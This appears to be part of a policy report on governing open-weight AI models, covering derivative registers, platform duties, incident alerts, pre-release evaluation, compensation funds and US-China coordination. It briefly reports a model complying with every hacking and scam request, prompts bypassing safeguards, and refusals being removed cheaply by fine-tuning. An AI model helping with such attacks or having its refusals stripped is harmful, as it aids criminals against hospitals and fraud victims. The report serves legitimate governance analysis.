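When two governments each wait for the other to block a release, only an agreement between them can end the deadlock, and that is the hardest of the proposed changes to obtain. Most of the other changes could start in one country or among a few companies. Nobody has published a budget for the whole set, so the costs below are rough estimates based on stated assumptions unless a source is named.

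### A register of derivatives

The standard safety card that Chae and colleagues propose would name a model's parents, list any other models that shaped its behaviour (for example by generating its training data), and report safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. About three-quarters of the 500 most popular models already have some safety information, but much of it is as vague as "may generate harmful content". Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance information a model's page contained, so waiting for users to demand better records is unlikely to work.

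A register would collect these declarations from all platforms, with each file's hash and a way to contact its maintainer. The platforms could run it jointly. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how fishing and farming communities manage shared resources without a private owner or a central regulator. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear membership, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that started small. This approach suits a register better than published weights, which anyone can take, because members can share the work of keeping records accurate and a platform that neglects its part can lose access to the data. American and Chinese platforms could both join without either government controlling the register.

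The register's main power would be to make members refuse any upload that neither names a parent model nor states that the model was trained from scratch. A site outside the scheme could attract users by accepting every upload, so a law would have to make membership a condition of doing business in a large market.

If people upload a million models a year and each declaration takes five minutes, uploaders would spend about 83,000 hours a year on declarations, equivalent to some 40 full-time jobs spread across the world. Platforms would have to do more work than that to compare declarations with fingerprints and settle disputes. A register would close most of the institutional gap in licence terms and tracing if enforcement is nearly complete, as the simulation of mandatory declaration showed. It would miss well-disguised derivatives and models that nobody uploads.

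### Common duties for platforms and inference providers

Tse and colleagues expect customer checks and usage monitoring to move to download platforms and the companies that deploy models. Each company now decides for itself how much checking and monitoring to do.

A duty to remove a model works much better when it applies to all large platforms. If one platform that supplies 70% of a model's users removes the model, and half of those users find it on another large site, 65% of all users keep access (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). If the duty covers platforms that supply 95% of users, and only a fifth of those users find the model elsewhere, 24% keep access (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2).

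Platforms and inference providers should have different duties because they have access to different information. Platforms host the model files, so they can check uploads against the register and a shared list of removed models. Inference providers can filter the prompts they receive and ask customers who want the filters off to identify themselves. Identity checks for every download would end anonymous use of thousands of harmless models, so they make sense only for models an evaluator has rated high-risk.

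National regulators would need the power to inspect these companies and fine them. The companies would pass the cost on to customers, who would also lose some privacy. The duties would close an institutional gap for hosted use and public downloads, but they would not affect people who run a saved copy on their own hardware.

### A body that can alert every host

The *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) asks for incident monitoring designed for AI and for governments to share threat intelligence across borders. A national cybersecurity agency could run the monitoring. It would need the power to make large hosts acknowledge an alert within hours and apply a temporary hold, and a rule protecting people who report problems in good faith.

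Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people. Three desks would take fifteen and cost roughly $3 million a year at $200,000 per person, which is a small sum for a government. Each host would also have to keep someone on call, which is harder for a small company.

Drupal fixes security flaws in private before announcing them, and this practice would suit a model that writes insecure code. But if a model has a dangerous ability, attackers would learn from a public announcement which model to download, and people who want the ability won't upgrade to a version without it. Alerts about dangerous abilities should therefore go privately to hosts and to whoever can protect the likely targets, and be published later.

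### An evaluator with access before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. CAISI can test weights that are already public without the developer's cooperation, but it needs that cooperation to test a model before release.

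The Centre for Future Generations recommends that government AI safety institutes lead the work on risk thresholds. It favours the British institute's "safety case" method, in which a developer makes precise claims about safety and supports each with evidence and argument. It also proposes placing outside specialists within the institutes, following the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly assess how new technologies affect compliance with its treaty.

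The evaluator would need the full weights for worst-case tests and the power to delay a release for a fixed period and to publish its findings. A power to block a release outright would be more useful for the worst cases but much easier to abuse, so a legislature should limit it to a short list of harms.

In its study of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so a serious test could cost about as much. At $5 million each, twenty tests a year would cost $100 million. Commercial developers could pay for their own tests, and public funds could pay for tests of university models. Testing also creates a risk that someone will steal the weights of a model that failed, which are the weights the evaluator wanted to keep private. That is a good reason to run the tests on the developer's machines.

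This would close the institutional gap before release in any country that adopted it. The evaluator could still miss an ability that better tools later bring out, and it would have no access to unreleased models from developers abroad.

### A compensation fund and a safe harbour

A fund could pay the customer in the bleach example if the shop went bankrupt and nobody could find the hobbyist. A public agency would run the fund and have the power to collect a levy from companies that earn money from open-weight models. It could also sue the responsible person if they were found later. If valid claims came to $50 million a year and the companies' annual revenue from open-weight models was $10 billion, a levy of 0.5% of that revenue would cover the claims.

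Proof is a bigger problem than money. The customer can use the shop's record of the conversation to show that a model gave her the advice. A fraud victim usually can't show that any model wrote the message, let alone which one. Requiring proof would exclude most fraud victims from a fund, but without that requirement the fund would become a general scheme for victims of crime, paid for by AI companies.

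Unlike a flat levy, compulsory insurance for businesses that deploy models would reward them for being careful, because insurers can charge careless customers more. Insurers would need data on past losses, which the incident body could supply. A fund and compulsory insurance would both narrow the institutional gap in compensation, except for the largest disasters, but would do little to prevent harm.

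A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain legal claims if it meets set conditions. One version would limit a developer's liability if outsiders had tested the model after hostile fine-tuning and the developer had published the results and acted on them. This would need legislation. The main losers would be victims who could no longer sue, but developers would have a reason to run tests that few of them run now.

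Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes protecting American AI companies from antitrust law if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The think tank argues that American releases are now voluntary and sporadic, so businesses can't plan around them and choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead.

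The independent evaluation is the most useful part of the proposal for safety, but the schedule could undermine it, because evaluators would face pressure to pass a model promised to customers by a certain date. The proposal also cites tests in which prompts bypassed the safeguards of Chinese models much more easily than those of American ones. This difference matters to a business that runs an unmodified model, but much less for deliberate misuse, because anyone can remove the refusals from either kind.

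### Paying for defences before open models catch up

AISI estimates that open models gain a new cyber skill four to seven months after closed models do. If defenders need nine months to find, fix and update the threatened software, they will finish two to five months after open models have the skill. Governments can speed up the fixes by funding them, and closed developers can help by giving defenders early access to their models.

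The repairs themselves may be cheap. If each of the 2,436 vulnerabilities that Z.ai's models found took two days to fix, the work would take one person about 22 years and cost $4.4 million at $200,000 a year. But much open-source software depends on volunteers, and somebody also has to install each fix in hospitals, factories and town halls. A cybersecurity agency could run the fund with an ordinary budget and no new legal powers. The Centre for Future Generations complains that European AI money goes mostly to computing and model training, and comparatively little goes to this kind of preparation.

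Hedlin proposes spending far more, and spending it on the models themselves, through an advance market commitment. The US government would promise to pay developers tens of billions of dollars for American open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* considers private incentives to develop robust safeguards limited, which makes a case for public money. But the value of the commitment would depend on its safety standard. If the standard required safeguards to withstand outside testers, no model might qualify for years. If it required only good behaviour before modification, the government would be paying for protection that can be removed for tens of dollars. Research grants and prizes for durable safeguards would be a better first step.

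### A US-China working group

In The Wire China, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper propose a technical working group of American and Chinese experts, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. If that went well, the group could draft shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and eventually red lines for closed models. The group would cost little, and it would need no powers of its own because each government would have to put the standards into effect.

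Their best argument is that open weights are unusually easy to check. Researchers in either country can download a model and test whether it meets the standard, so neither side has to trust the other's report. They also point out that both governments have begun this work separately. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank close to the government has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

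However, the easy check is possible only after publication. It can prove that a developer broke the agreement, but by then nobody can recall the model. To prevent a bad release, each side would have to accept the other's word about tests on unpublished weights or let inspectors in. Checking after publication would still give a government a reason not to cheat.

China may already have a registration process that could include such a test. Companies have had to register some technology transfers in advance since 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Six days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. The scheme exists to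 control technology, but Beijing could also require companies to submit a safety result when they register.

Diplomacy has moved further on AI in general than on open weights. In July 2026, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the US and China, backed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). In September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent highlighted an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called the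 American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The United States and China could each use safety standards to hurt the other's companies, as Loke and Casper acknowledge. Hedlin thinks an American proposal would look like a pretext for that unless the United States had leading open models that the rules would also restrict. A wider forum might not help. China hosts the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July, according to the Atlantic Council. Washington would probably distrust a standard written there. A working group could narrow the coordination gap for the two countries that matter most, but not for a capable developer in a third country.

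### A dangerous ability found after thirty days

Suppose a developer publishes a strong model under a permissive licence. By day 30, people have downloaded it 400,000 times and uploaded 600 derivatives, and fifteen inference providers sell access to it. That day, two university teams confirm that cheap fine-tuning enables the model to break into a type of network equipment that many hospitals use.

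**Under present arrangements**, the teams spend the first hour working out whom to tell. They email the developer and a cybersecurity agency. An ordinary report to Hugging Face would be public, so attackers could read it. The new channel between Washington and Beijing might help if the developer is Chinese, but the White House hasn't said what counts as an incident. As of mid-November, public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

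Within a day, the developer can add filters to its own service and delete the model's page, which prompts volunteers to save copies. Inference providers read about it in the press, and each decides what to do. After a week, most of the large ones have filtered or dropped the model, and platforms have removed derivatives with its name in the title, but renamed ones are still up. Businesses are checking their products, though some can't tell which model is inside. The equipment maker has started on a fix, if anyone has sent it the details. By the end of the month, careful users have installed a corrected version of the model, while people with fine-tuned versions are waiting for their maintainers to update them.

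Under the proposed arrangements, an evaluator has already tested the model. The evaluator missed the ability because the software tools that make the attack work appeared later, but it still has its test set-up and staff who know the model. In the first hour, the university teams send their evidence privately to the incident body. The duty officer checks it and sends the files' hashes to every registered host. Inference providers turn on stricter filters, a step they can easily reverse, and platforms suspend downloads for 72 hours. The officer also warns the other government.

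Within a day, the evaluator has reproduced the result and the equipment maker has the technical details. The register lists 480 of the 600 derivatives, so platforms suspend those too. During the first week, a fingerprint search finds 80 of the other 120, and staff check each match before acting. Some maintainers appeal successfully because their small, specialised models have lost the ability. An independent panel decides whether the suspension continues. By the end of the month, maintainers have received notice of the corrected version through the register, and the equipment maker has distributed its fix. The incident body has also published a report, and hospitals that suffered a break-in can apply to the compensation fund.

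With invented but plausible figures, the use that still goes on without either a filter or a corrected model a month after the discovery might look like this:

| Who is using the model | Share of use on day 30 | Unprotected a month later, at present | Unprotected a month later, with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of inference providers | 60% | 20% | 3% |
| Businesses with their own copies | 25% | 12.5% | 5% |
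| Individuals with no harmful aim | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| People who want the dangerous ability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Total | 100% | 45.5% | 20% |

The changes cut unprotected use by more than half, but the last group keeps all its copies. Hosts in countries that ignore the alert also keep theirs, and the 40 derivatives that nobody recognised stay online.

The earlier warning to the equipment maker does more to address that last group than any takedown. If hospitals have fixed 30% of their equipment after a month at present and would have fixed 60% with the changes, the share that attackers can still break into falls from 70% to 40%. That removes about 43% of their targets without affecting any copy of the model.

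### Who would bear the burden

Most universities and start-ups could not afford a $5 million test. Whether a developer needs one should depend on what the model can do, and public money should cover it when the developer can't. Someone who fine-tunes a small model would only have to fill in a declaration. A small team that builds a model near the frontier would face the full test, because the danger doesn't depend on the developer's size.

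The concern about concentration is harder to answer. Three companies handle about 88% of the requests that American businesses send to AI models through paid connections, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a developer of open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Governments can reduce this effect by testing closed models just as strictly, letting small hosts share filters, and keeping the largest companies from dominating the bodies that write the rules. Large companies would probably keep some advantage, since they can spread fixed costs over more customers.

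Any system that can suspend a model everywhere within hours could be used for censorship. A government could call a model a security threat because it discusses a massacre or a corruption scandal. The law should therefore list the harms that justify an alert, make each suspension expire unless an independent body renews it, and require the reasons to be published. The register can also record a model's parent models without publishing its uploader's name. These protections depend on independent courts, so a country that lacks such courts should not be able to trigger a suspension elsewhere on its own.

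### National self-reliance

Many countries use open weights to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and another 4 do so for part of their work. If new releases stopped, more than half of those projects would lose their source of better models.

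That possibility comes from Beijing as well as Washington. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a CNAS commentary from October, describes that month's draft export controls as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through a paid connection, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Beijing dropped the automatic approval for open-source technology, foreign customers could still pay for access to Chinese models but could no longer run new ones themselves, which would leave them with the dependence they were trying to avoid.

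The proposed alert system threatens a country's self-reliance less than chip-level checks would. It can't switch off a copy running on a government's own servers, for the same reason it can't switch off a criminal's copy. An evaluator that blocked releases would be a greater threat than the alert system, and countries that depend on open models have a fair claim to a say in its standards.

The Centre for Future Generations argues that if Europe adopts Chinese models uncritically, it will only swap one dependence for another. It proposes directing part of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in yearly public procurement toward European open-weight developers and favoring products with published safety evaluations. It opposes a general requirement to buy open models, because closed ones will often be better.

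### Whether resilience would be a better use of the effort

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look for another way. If it's the second, money spent on registers and evaluators might protect more people if it went to software fixes, backups, DNA screening and hospital capacity instead. These measures help protect against misuse of every copy of a model, including copies no authority can find, as well as misuse of closed models and attacks that don't use AI.

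This is the strongest objection to the programme, and the hospital example supports much of it. But making something harder to use still stops many people, and building resilience takes time, which a staged release or temporary suspension can provide. Some harms also can't be fixed the way software can. No patch can undo the harm to the victim of a fake sexual image, and new vaccines take far longer to reach people than a model file takes to copy.

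The Centre for Future Generations accepts that some misuse will happen whatever the safeguards, and asks governments to fund both resilience and safer releases. It also suggests protecting the specialised data needed to train a model for a dangerous purpose. Governments could do this by requiring verified access, as medical research databases already do.

The benefits of resilience would also be uneven. The same submission reports AI adoption at 55% among European enterprises overall and 17% among small and medium-sized ones. If defensive AI tools spread the same way, smaller firms would get them last, unless governments paid for installation and training as well as the tools.
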